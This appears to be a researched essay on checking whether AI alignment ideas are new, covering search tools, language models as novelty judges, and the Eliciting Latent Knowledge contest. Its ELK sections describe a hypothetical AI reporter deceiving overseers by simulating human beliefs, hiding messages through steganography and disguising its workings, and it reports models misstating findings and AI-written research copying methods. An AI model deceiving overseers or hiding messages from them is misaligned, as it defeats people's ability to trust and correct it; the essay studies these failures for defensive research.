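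Situate's author uses a reranker in the private version and reports slightly better accuracy. Bergman offers a similar feature that uses OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to rate the relevance of each article on the current page of results, based on a summary. A summary may omit the one relevant paragraph, and it is harder to know whether a language model can reliably tell that two ideas are the same.

### What thresholds and update dates leave out

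Situate's threshold of 5 karma removes a lot of noise but, like the threshold in the 2020 tagging campaign, it is stricter for older documents. It probably also excludes useful late comments. A comment on an old proposal saying where the idea first appeared is especially useful for checking novelty, but it may get no votes because hardly anyone is still reading.

In September 2026, another search tool, Scry, ranked 51,890 LessWrong posts in a single search, about 15,700 more than Situate covers. Some of the extra posts appeared after Situate's last update, and many of the others probably have less than 5 karma.

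How recently a search engine was updated matters most on fast-moving topics, where several people may have the same idea within weeks. Situate had nothing from after 19 April when its author announced it, so it almost certainly couldn't find the posts announcing it or Rumble. Bergman's engine was missing roughly the latest month of posts when Bergman shared it. Rumble checks for new posts every few hours. A searcher who uses an engine whose index stops at a fixed date should look through newer posts separately, which is manageable if the gap is short.

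### Scry

Scry lets an AI agent search forums and academic papers together. Its author announced it around the end of 2025, on LessWrong in *Show LW* and on the EA Forum in *Announcing Scry*. The user asks a question in ordinary language, and an agent such as Claude Code writes a database query to answer it. The query can combine search by meaning, using embeddings, with exact conditions on words, dates, authors or karma. For example, an agent could look for papers from before 2020 that discuss the idea of superposition without using the word.

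One user in the EA Forum discussion thought Scry did a decent job of finding experts on an academic paper, but was limited by having only arXiv and various forums. By September 2026 it had grown to include most of the forums and blogs in its author's field of interest, 90 million full-text academic papers and a database of the citations between papers, according to *Show EA programmatic internet research* (2026). Scry adds new LessWrong posts in under 15 minutes, while papers take longer.

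Scry's *Programmatic internet research* shows how to search for an idea without using its name. Its example is Goodhart's law, which is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The query uses three descriptions of the problem: one about metrics in general, one about schools that teach to the test, and one about an AI that maximises its reward without doing its task. Scry averages the embeddings of these descriptions and ranks LessWrong posts by similarity to the average, leaving out any that contain the word "Goodhart". The search took nine seconds. The top three results were a post on specification gaming (similarity 0.701), a report on improving teaching (0.687) and a post on AIs that seek "fitness" (0.683).

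Averaging helps here because the three descriptions share the idea and differ in everything else, although it hurts when applied to documents. Suppose each description's embedding has a similarity of 0.71 to the idea, and the remaining parts, about schools or AIs, are unrelated to each other. The average then has a similarity of 0.87 to the idea. Someone checking their own idea can describe it in several settings, ideally with different vocabulary in each, and average the embeddings.

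The demonstration searches only the first passage of each post, so it would miss an idea that appears further down. This is easy to fix by removing the condition that restricts the query to first passages. The query already keeps the highest score for each post, so it would then rank posts by their best-matching passage.

Scry's author argued in a Manifund funding request, *SOTA public research database search tool*, that not finding a document can be even more valuable than finding one, because Scry can search exhaustively. The argument is strong for exact conditions, since the agent can establish with certainty whether any post in the database contains two particular words. It is weaker for ideas, because a search by meaning scores every post and somebody has to decide how far down the list to read. A post containing the idea may be ranked too low for anyone to open it.

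Scry also reports results on DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 research questions from Google that each require a complete and correct set of answers. An agent using Scry got 71.8% fully right, compared with 66.1% for Google's research agent. These questions are about the web in general, though, and an alignment idea is harder to recognise than a fact.

The discussion under the EA Forum announcement includes a more specific warning, an error that Claude Opus 4.5 made while using the database. A reader wondered how well the forum represented the wider effective altruism community, and Scry's author put the question to the model. Its answer included the claim that 99% of tagged posts, weighted by karma, were about AI. A reader thought this must be wrong, because none of the forum's four most popular posts was about AI. Two were about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, one was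 about earning money to give away, and one was about health. Scry's author agreed, said that the data was good but the model had made a rare error, and corrected the answer.

The reader caught the mistake by thinking of famous posts that contradicted it. If an agent wrongly reported that nobody had proposed an idea, only someone who already knew the earlier post could catch the error that way. Asking the agent for its query and the closest matches, and reading those, is therefore safer than relying on its conclusion.

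There was a smaller error in the same discussion. A user asked which researchers' work was closest to a post by the philosopher Toby Ord, then asked the people listed whether the list was accurate. One replied that they had only posted a link to the paper and hadn't written it. Anyone using such a list to settle who had an idea first should open the original, since the name and date may come from the link post.

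Scry can also repeat a query automatically and send an email when the results change. An author who spends months developing an idea could use this to learn of similar work as it appears, instead of after publishing their own.

### LessWrong's own tools

LessWrong's team tried a meaning-based tool before Situate or Rumble existed. In *Seeking Beta Users for LessWrong-Integrated LLM Chat*, a team member invited volunteers to test a chat window that automatically fetched relevant LessWrong posts and comments for Claude to use in its answers. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and used OpenAI embeddings to find the posts and comments. The team had no way to charge for it, so only selected users got access.

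One volunteer already spent a lot of time looking for work related to their own posts and wanted the chat to find it. Another hoped to find posts that explored similar topics under different names. A third was writing up alignment ideas and pointed out that much of the public work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how agents reason and act, was old. It had been imported from an earlier forum and got less attention than recent posts.

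The chat had limits for novelty checks. It ran only one search per conversation, so someone who asked about "superposition" and then thought of "entanglement" had to start a new chat. It also considered karma when choosing posts to fetch, which favours well-known posts over obscure ones. The team planned to give more weight to similarity.

In 2026, LessWrong's ordinary search still didn't offer search by meaning. In a comment on Rumble's announcement, Situate's author called the site's current search methods "quite imprecise" and hoped that semantic search would become a core feature. The author had earlier predicted that LessWrong's team could easily build semantic search and make that part of Situate obsolete.

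Several Wikipedia editions have been testing a combination of keyword and meaning-based search since March 2026 (Diff, *Introducing Mediawiki Code2Code Search*, 2026). The same combination would suit alignment, because a keyword search reliably finds an unusual term such as "mesa-optimizer", while a search by meaning can find earlier work that described the idea before anyone coined the term.

Until LessWrong combines the two kinds of search, a searcher can run them separately and use the overlap in results to estimate how many relevant posts both missed. This estimate is less reliable with two meaning-based engines. Rumble's author thinks embedding models all do practically the same thing, and if that is right, Situate and Rumble will tend to miss the same posts.

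## Language models as judges of novelty

Researchers increasingly ask a language model whether an idea is new, instead of reading through a search engine's results themselves. The model has to find the earlier work and judge whether it states the same idea. Since 2025, models have found published results that specialists had overlooked for decades, but their judgements of novelty are much less dependable and can change when somebody rewords the question.

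### Published solutions to "open" problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and both the problems and other people's solutions are scattered over many sources. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, collects the problems on a website that marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. Each "open" label was therefore the result of a novelty check, and nobody knew how often such checks missed existing solutions.

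*AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Sawhney was browsing the site that month when he saw problem 339, which seemed to him too straightforward to be open. The problem came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, far too many to check by hand. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and its first answer named a paper with the solution. He and Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then had GPT-5 look up every problem marked open. It found published solutions to ten and substantial partial results on ten more.

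Several of these would have been very hard to find by keyword. Problem 515 is about an integral, and its solution follows from a paper that covers a more general subject and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The answer to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a paper, and even a published review of that paper had overlooked it.

GPT-5 found a partial answer to problem 750 in an earlier paper, but it took an extra step to connect the paper to the problem. Erdős had asked whether a certain kind of infinite network exists in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no connections among them. The paper described networks in which nearly all of any m points fall into two groups, with no connections inside either group. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger group is the set of unconnected points Erdős asked for.

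In mathematics, it is easier to judge whether two ideas match, because a theorem has an exact statement. Sawhney and Sellke could read each paper and check that it settled the problem, but it is rarely as clear whether two proposals for controlling an AI are the same.

### How OpenAI staff misdescribed the finds

Sellke accurately announced that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references that he personally didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

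The phrase "found solutions" can mean finding a proof or finding a reference to one. The Decoder criticised another OpenAI researcher for also using the phrase despite knowing what GPT-5 had done. The solutions were already in the literature, but they were missing from Bloom's list and unknown to the people who relied on it.

Howlett reports that by February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature search. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 conjectures marked open. It dealt with 13 of them, finding earlier solutions to eight and apparently new solutions to five. For 24 problems, people found comparable literature only after an AI system had produced a result.

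AI has since produced the first solutions to more of the problems. Bloom notes in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which he co-wrote, that many of these problems were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. A solution can therefore be the first on record simply because hardly anyone had tried to find one.

### What a failed search by a model is worth

Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting reports that GPT-5 and other models had searched for a solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably contains no solution.

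The certificate is more reliable for Bloom's list than it would be for alignment ideas, because somebody has already looked for a solution to each problem on the list, which lowers the chance that one exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's search has a recall of 80%. If the chance that a solution exists is 10% before the search, the formula for empty searches gives a chance of about 2% after the search finds nothing. For an alignment idea with a 60% chance of already existing, the same failed search leaves a 23% chance.

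Even careful checks miss prior work. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped a problem from an earlier version after its answer turned up in the literature during a review. For the First Proof project, eleven mathematicians set problems from their own unpublished work and tested them on language models beforehand to make sure that no answers were available. One of them, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, had overlooked a partial proof that survived in an archived copy of his own website. Some alignment ideas also first appeared on old personal pages.

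A model can also repeat earlier work without citing it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It eventually gave them an elegant proof of a lower bound, and they found a construction that matched the bound exactly. They then learned that a paper by Noga Alon had given the same result nearly three years earlier, with an identical proof. When they asked GPT-5 Pro for information about the question in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper.

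Anyone who develops an idea with a model should therefore ask about prior work separately and open every source it cites. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references in their searches. But GPT-5 also told Guruswami and Gopalan that one of them had asked the question on a public website and received an answer, and neither claim was true.

### Plagiarism in AI-written research

In the Erdős searches, people asked a model to find old work, but a model can also present an old method as new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copied methods in 50 AI-written research documents. Of these, 36 were newly generated proposals on topics the experts knew well, four were examples from an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, and ten were showcase papers by the AI Scientist, a system that automates machine learning research.

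The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original method, to 5, for one that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check, who confirmed it in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure is 36% if it includes documents for which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach those authors.

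One confirmed copy used the term "resonance graph" where the earlier paper used "weighted adjacency matrix", but the two methods matched step by step. Expert reviewers in Si's study had read this proposal without noticing the match. They were rating its novelty, whereas Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. People also miss old ideas when they aren't searching for them, so a model shouldn't have to be perfect to be useful.

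Telling experts to expect plagiarism may also lead them to exaggerate similarities. In four cases, the earlier paper's authors lowered the score by at least two points. Gupta and Pruthi didn't run the same search on human-written proposals, so the 24% doesn't show that models copy more than people do.

They also tested whether software could catch such copies. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then measured how often two models from 2024 detected the copying.

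| What the model could use | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| Only what it remembered from training | 32.7% | 1.3% |

GPT-4o's searches found about 77% of the sources (68.5/89.0) and Claude's about 58%, assuming the models recognised a source they had found as often as one they were given. Finding a source was therefore a bigger obstacle than recognising it. The plagiarism detector Turnitin caught none of a sample of 36 proposals, nor did OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers by meaning.

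The Erdős finds suggest that newer models search much better, so these detection rates are probably out of date. Testing newer models the same way would still leave a problem, because all 480 proposals were copies and a program that called everything a copy would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how often a model would wrongly dismiss a new idea as a copy.

### Comparing models with peer reviewers

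Peer reviews provide examples of new ideas as well as old ones. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) uses them to build a benchmark, RINoBench. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. Each idea has a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), based on the reviewers' ratings. The model being tested reads a summary of the idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 works cited by the paper. It then gives its own score and explains it.

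Schopf and Färber tried seven models on 277 of the ideas. Their main measure, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each of the five scores, then averages the five results. GPT-5 did best, with 17.2 out of 100, but choosing scores at random would get about 18.5. GPT-5's scores differed from the reviewers' by 0.93 points on average, more than the 0.86 points from answering 3 every time. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly gave any idea a 1.

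The models' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, according to another model's count. Someone checking an idea should therefore pay more attention to the explanation than to the score.

Reviewers are an imperfect standard too. Schopf and Färber started with 6,410 papers and dropped the 45% on which reviewers' novelty ratings differed by more than one point. That left only papers on which reviewers roughly agreed, and nobody measured how well a single reviewer would have predicted the final score. Reviewers had also rated novelty and significance together, so a new but unimportant idea could get a low score.

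*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared written comments instead of scores, using 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. Models read what each paper's introduction claimed was new, then wrote positive, neutral and negative comments. The best model covered only 27% of the points that reviewers had made about novelty. This is unsurprising, because a model can't tell from a paper's claims alone whether somebody else had the idea earlier. Adding text retrieved by a search lowered the coverage of most models.

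Four language-processing specialists agreed well in this study (0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But they were judging which of two models had written the better comments, so the figure doesn't show how well people agree about novelty. One of the automatic measures also unfairly favoured the models because it gave higher scores to comments that closely followed the authors' claims. GPT-4o scored 3.7 out of 5 on it, while the human reviewers scored 2.8.

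### Verdicts that change with the prompt

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models as novelty judges on clearer cases, using papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The novel papers had ratings in the top tenth of their area, and most of their reviewers praised their originality while none disputed it. The weak papers had ratings in the bottom tenth, and most of their reviewers disputed their originality while none praised it. A second test replaced the weak papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one attempt, without searching the literature.

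Some models did well. When judging one idea at a time, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a macro-F1 of 80.5 on the human-written ideas and 88.9 on the mixed set. Its score on the mixed set rose to 92.5 when the definition of novelty was removed from its instructions. These scores are far higher than those on RINoBench, but judges here chose between only two answers and saw no borderline cases. All the novel ideas also came from highly rated papers, so a judge could score well by recognising a good paper rather than novelty.

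The same study found that small changes to a prompt could have large effects. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked it to pick the novel one. Another left out the reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. On the mixed set, this change cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and altered its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. The altered verdicts show that the judge is unstable even if some of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

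On human-written pairs, the same change moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A model that seems consistent on one kind of idea may therefore be inconsistent on another. Someone using a model to judge novelty can at least ask the question in several forms and distrust the answer if it changes.

Giving the judges five abstracts of related papers improved some judges' scores by at most 16 points and sometimes made other judges worse. One judge had correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but after reading papers that presented each concept separately, it wrongly dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients", although none of those papers contradicted the idea's novelty. GPT-5.6, a newer model, was allowed unlimited web searches but scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did with the five abstracts, and cost ten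 times as much.

Sternlicht and colleagues also asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were machine-written. The researchers chose mostly hard pairs, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong. The professor spent about ten minutes on each pair and preferred the human-written idea in all 30. The result comes from only one person, but it suggests that a patient expert can still correct mistakes made by the best model judges.

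A smaller study found fairly good agreement between a model and people. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, had three doctoral students and a version of GPT-5.6 rate 20 machine-written ideas on RINoBench's five-point scale. The model's ratings correlated at 0.68 with the students' average when the ideas were compared with a supplied set of papers, and at 0.50 when the comparison included papers from a web search.

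These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 20 ideas. Rough 95% intervals run from 0.3 to 0.9 for the supplied papers and from 0.1 to 0.8 for the web search. The students also relied on papers that GPT-5.6 had found, so if its search missed an earlier source, they would probably have made the same mistake as the model.

### A scoring rule and a missing forum post

Some systems calculate a novelty score from a search instead of relying entirely on a model's verdict. *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-step rule. Its scores run from 0 to 5, but the version here divides them by 5 to give a scale from 0 to 1.

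1. A language model estimates how novel the idea is. Call this estimate L.
2. The program searches Semantic Scholar for related papers and computes the cosine similarity between each paper's embedding and the idea's.
3. It combines the highest similarity with the average: w = 0.6 × highest + 0.4 × average.
4. It converts w into a similarity-based novelty score, S = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−12(w − 0.72))). S is 0.5 when w is 0.72, and falls steeply as w rises past that point.
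5. The final score is 0.7 × S + 0.3 × L.

Suppose an author proposes an idea that an old Alignment Forum post already states. The model rates the idea as rather unoriginal, with an L of 0.3. Semantic Scholar doesn't index the post, so the search returns ten loosely related papers, each with a similarity of, say, 0.54. The highest and average similarities are then both 0.54, so S is 0.90 and the final score is 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72.

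If the index contained the post, and the post matched the idea exactly, it would replace one of the ten papers. The highest similarity would be 1 and the average 0.59. S would fall to 0.20 and the final score to 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.23. Leaving one post out of the index therefore makes an old idea look fairly novel instead of clearly unoriginal. The model's estimate can't make up for the missing post, because the final score would still be 0.63 even if the post was in the model's training data and the model set L to 0 as a result.

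The table adds two more invented cases, with L still at 0.3.

| Case | Highest similarity | Average similarity | S | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old idea, post not indexed | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Old idea, post indexed and an exact match | 1 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Old idea, post indexed but in different words | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| New idea on a crowded topic | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

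In the last two cases the rule ranks the ideas the wrong way round. The reworded old idea scores as more novel than the new one because many papers discuss the new idea's topic, and texts can have similar embeddings without making the same proposal.

The rule matches human judgements of novelty better than either of its parts, with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the model's estimate alone and 0.70 for similarity alone. Wang and colleagues picked the weights that gave the highest correlation, so the correlation would probably be slightly lower on new data.

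### Which collections the systems search

Most of these systems search only for academic papers. LigBench, the AI Scientist and the proposal generator that Gupta and Pruthi used all search Semantic Scholar. RINoBench also takes its related works from there and leaves out any idea with fewer than five in the index, so an idea that grew mainly out of forum posts would probably not have qualified. The GPT-5.6 agent that Sternlicht and colleagues tested could search the web, but only for papers. GPT-5 had no such restriction in the Erdős searches, so a similar search for an alignment idea could reach LessWrong.

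The ideas judged in these tests come from conference papers and machine-written proposals, not from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. LigBench comes closest, because "AI Safety" is one of the 11 topics on which models generated ideas. The results therefore give little direct evidence of how well a model would judge informal writing, such as whether a post about corrigibility is new compared with a comment from 2012.

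LessWrong's comments contain good material for such a test. In one case, a commenter recognised the fixed 50% rule for a shutdown button from an earlier post, which provides two differently worded documents and a knowledgeable person's judgement that they match. Armstrong's exchange about utility indifference and false beliefs provides a near miss, where two ideas look alike but differ. Gupta and Pruthi's test lacked such cases. A good judge should identify the 50% rule as old and Armstrong's idea as different from the one it resembles.

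AI systems that do research need such checks for their own ideas. A later version of the AI Scientist uses an agent that searches Semantic Scholar repeatedly until it decides whether an idea is new. Sternlicht and colleagues compared this agent and another purpose-built checker with ordinary prompts to the same models. Their cheapest prompt beat both checkers by 8 to 29 points, at as little as 1/32 of the cost. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed plagiarism in three of the AI Scientist's ten earlier showcase papers.

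An automated alignment researcher with the same kind of check would also miss ideas that appear only on forums. A finished proposal needs its own search, even if librarian agents surveyed known methods at the start of the project. That search could include an index of forum posts, such as Scry's. The system could then show the closest passages to a person who knows the subject, with the model's explanation of how each differs from the proposal.

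## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest: sorting and answering many similar proposals

A novelty judge, human or machine, usually assesses one proposal at a time. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, received 197 proposals for solving one problem, and many were alike. It grouped them by the arguments that defeat them and published the groups, so anyone with a similar idea can look up the idea and its known flaw.

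### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that look good. But the video would look just as good if the plan swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow to predict the video. The problem is to train another part, the reporter, to use what the predictor has represented to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

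People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. A "direct translator", which puts the predictor's internal representation of the situation into human terms, would get all of these cases right, and so would a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person, and the training examples include no such case. Training may well produce the human simulator, because imitating a person's reasoning could be simpler than translating the predictor's unfamiliar concepts.

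Christiano and colleagues treat the research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can then argue that the situation is impossible or revise the method. The breaker needs only one possible situation, however unlikely, but the reporter's answer must be clearly wrong and the AI must know that it is wrong.

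In one round, the builder asks a person to operate the vault and try to fool other people, then trains the reporter on the operator's answers. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that an ordinary observer might not check. A reporter that imitates this observer would then answer wrongly. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100. This reporter answers perfectly in training but misses an attack that relies on physics nobody understands. The builder then adds AI assistants to teach the operator new science. The breaker answers that explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did.

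### The entries and prizes

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that survived every known counterexample. The method didn't have to be new to the organisers, whose main aims included helping people understand the problem well enough to contribute. They also gave $11,000 to four people for earlier proposals, and added the counterexamples to those proposals to the list that entrants had to address.

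The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the organisers had received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people by 14 January and awarded $70,000 for this first batch. The Center's *ELK prize results* gives the final totals: 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

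The results post describes 16 families of proposals that together cover about 90% of the entries, though it describes seven of the families only briefly. It names the people behind the best entries in six of the families. The table counts joint entries once.

| Shared idea | Entries named | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter if its answers help another AI | 16 | The reporter hides information in its answers |
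| Penalise the reporter for using too much of the predictor | 6 | Predicting what a person will believe can take less information than finding the truth |
| Train reporters for a series of ever stronger predictors | 3 | A stronger predictor may start to use an entirely new way of predicting |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The best compression may itself simulate human beliefs |
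| Require similar answers when the predictor's state is similar | 1 | A small change, like adding "not" to a sentence, can mean a big change in the world |
| Change one answer inside the predictor and check that the others still make sense | 1 | The reporter may read the change as a coded instruction and make up a consistent story |

The organisers had underestimated how similar the proposals would be, and had already considered most of the approaches themselves. Entrants submitted their proposals privately, so many probably reached the same idea without seeing each other's work. But they all started from the same report and list of counterexamples, which would have pushed them in similar directions. People working on a problem without a shared starting point would probably overlap less.

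### Rewarding a reporter for helping another AI

The most popular family of proposals grew out of a simpler idea. A human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video looks the same, whereas an honest reporter's answers depend on what really happened, so the builder could reward answers that vary with the predictor's state. But the reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's state to choose at random among all the stories that fit the video.

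Random answers shouldn't be useful to anyone, so many entrants added a second AI and rewarded the reporter for helping it. In the most common version, the second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. In other versions, the second AI predicts future observations or defends the sensors.

The breaker replies that the reporter could use steganography, which means hiding a message in innocent-looking text. Suppose the reporter can phrase each answer in four ways. Its choice of phrasing then conveys two bits per answer, so ten answers convey 20 bits. That is enough to distinguish about a million states of the predictor, even if every answer describes what a deceived person would believe.

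Some entrants blocked this by allowing only short, fixed answers such as yes and no, and by requiring the answers to be consistent with each other so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. The organisers then needed a harder counterexample, in which the reporter hides its message in its answers about facts that the video leaves open. As an extreme example, any answer about what is happening on the far side of the moon fits with everything else. Excluding irrelevant questions would rule out that example, but if tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

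| Proposal | What defeats it | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Random choice among stories that fit the video | Honourable mention for the best |
| Reward answers that help another AI | Messages hidden in phrasing or arbitrary answers | Honourable mention |
| Also limit the wording and require consistency | Messages hidden in facts that the video leaves open | Prize |

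The organisers gave prizes only for the last version because defeating it required the substantial new assumption that the reporter can efficiently encode a message in a consistent story.

### Limiting what the reporter can read

The next most popular family of proposals relies on the two kinds of reporter needing different information. An honest reporter needs the predictor's conclusions about the diamond, while a human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The 2021 report had already discussed penalising a reporter for relying on results the predictor computes late.

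In its counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that point, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but may not yet be able to predict whether the robber will take it. A reporter trained to answer early will therefore report what people will believe.

Entrants tried other penalties. Some penalised the reporter for each activation it read. Suppose the reporter must read 50 activations to find out whether the diamond is there, but in some cases needs only 20 to predict what a person will believe. At one point per activation, its penalty in those cases is 30 points lower if it reports the human belief. Others trained another model to reconstruct the video from the activations the reporter had read, and penalised the reporter if the reconstruction succeeded. This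 can also favour reporting the human belief, because the activations that reveal it may incur a lower penalty than those that reveal the truth.

Fixing in advance which activations the reporter may read would stop it from favoring those that take less computation to use. But the predictor may not always store a given kind of fact in the same place, in which case an honest reporter couldn't find it. Giving each reporter a random selection of activations doesn't help either if nearly every selection that reveals the truth also reveals what a person will believe.

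The organisers said the arguments against some of these penalties were "not technically the same counterexample" as the one in the report, "although they have identical structure". They found it unclear whether such an entry deserved a prize, but most entries had other features that needed a more complicated reply. So even the people who wrote the counterexamples couldn't always say whether one was new.

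### Looking up an answer

The contest's judges asked whether a known argument already defeated a proposal, not whether the proposal was new, so an old idea could win and a new one could lose. This is often easier to judge than novelty, because a reader can see that two proposals fail in the same way without deciding whether they are the same idea.

Someone who now thinks of rewarding a reporter for helping another AI can find that family of proposals in the results post, along with the problem of hidden messages, the usual repairs and why they fail, so they can start from the last counterexample instead of the first. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's *ELK contest submission* makes this easier because it opens with the organisers' name for its category. In their version, the AI has to rely on the reporter's answers to make its own predictions, so it would lose useful information if the reporter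 were a human simulator.

The catalogue also lets reviewers avoid writing the same rejection repeatedly. The 16 families cover about 177 entries, so each written answer addresses an average of about 11. The rules also allowed the organisers to post a counterexample to a popular idea during the contest, and every new entry then had to address it. They answered proposals for extra or sturdier sensors partly by citing the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which they had written about earlier suggestions. It explains that a human simulator could also predict the new sensors' readings, and that the AI might tamper with any sensor it finds.

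Other parts of alignment could use the same format. The coin example would work as a reply to many new proposals to compensate an AI for being shut down, and moderators could link to it when they reject a new user's post.

### Proposals that don't fit their category

A reviewer who sorts a proposal into the wrong family may dismiss it with an argument that doesn't apply. This nearly happened to one entrant, whose proposal the organisers had put in the family about helping another AI. The entrant proposed a model that takes a question and an answer and generates the activations that would go with them. To answer a new question, the system would choose the answer that best accounts for the predictor's actual activations.

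The entrant objected that hidden messages wouldn't help this model, because its training rewards matching the real activations accurately, not passing information. An organiser realised that they had been discussing a different submission by the same entrant. The organiser agreed that this one seemed more promising than the versions that steganography defeats, and sketched a new counterexample closer to the one about the robber. The proposal may still fail, but the standard answer for its category didn't show that.

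Outsiders can't easily check for other such cases, because the organisers published summaries of the families and left entrants to post their own proposals. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It didn't plan to correct mistakes, and it warned that not winning a prize wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

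A counterexample in the catalogue also shows only that a method can fail, not that it probably will. In the counterexample to another family of proposals, a human simulator disguises its own workings. One critic objected that, by one published method, disguising a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years. An organiser replied that the disguise multiplies the simulator's computation by a fixed factor, while an honest reporter could need arbitrarily more. The critic accepted this as a worst-case argument but still expected the disguise to fail in practice. An engineer who wants a method that usually works shouldn't reject one just because it appears in the catalogue.

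### The most popular idea in 2026

The catalogue dates from 2022, and researchers have since built something very close to its most popular proposal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions, as it does in a sparse autoencoder.

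The new system uses the contest's idea of rewarding a reporter when another AI can guess the predictor's activations from what the reporter writes. The main difference is that the new system writes a free-form description, whereas the contest's reporter answers people's questions. Its developers also wanted a useful tool for examining current models rather than a method that would work in every possible case.

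Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt independently proposed a similar design in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as the 2026 paper. A search for "autoencoder" could easily miss the contest results, which don't use the word. "Steganography" is a better search term because it appears in both the contest results and the paper.

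The method has been useful despite its known counterexample. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing the data that produced the motive. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it. The 2022 catalogue explains why the idea might fail but predates these results.

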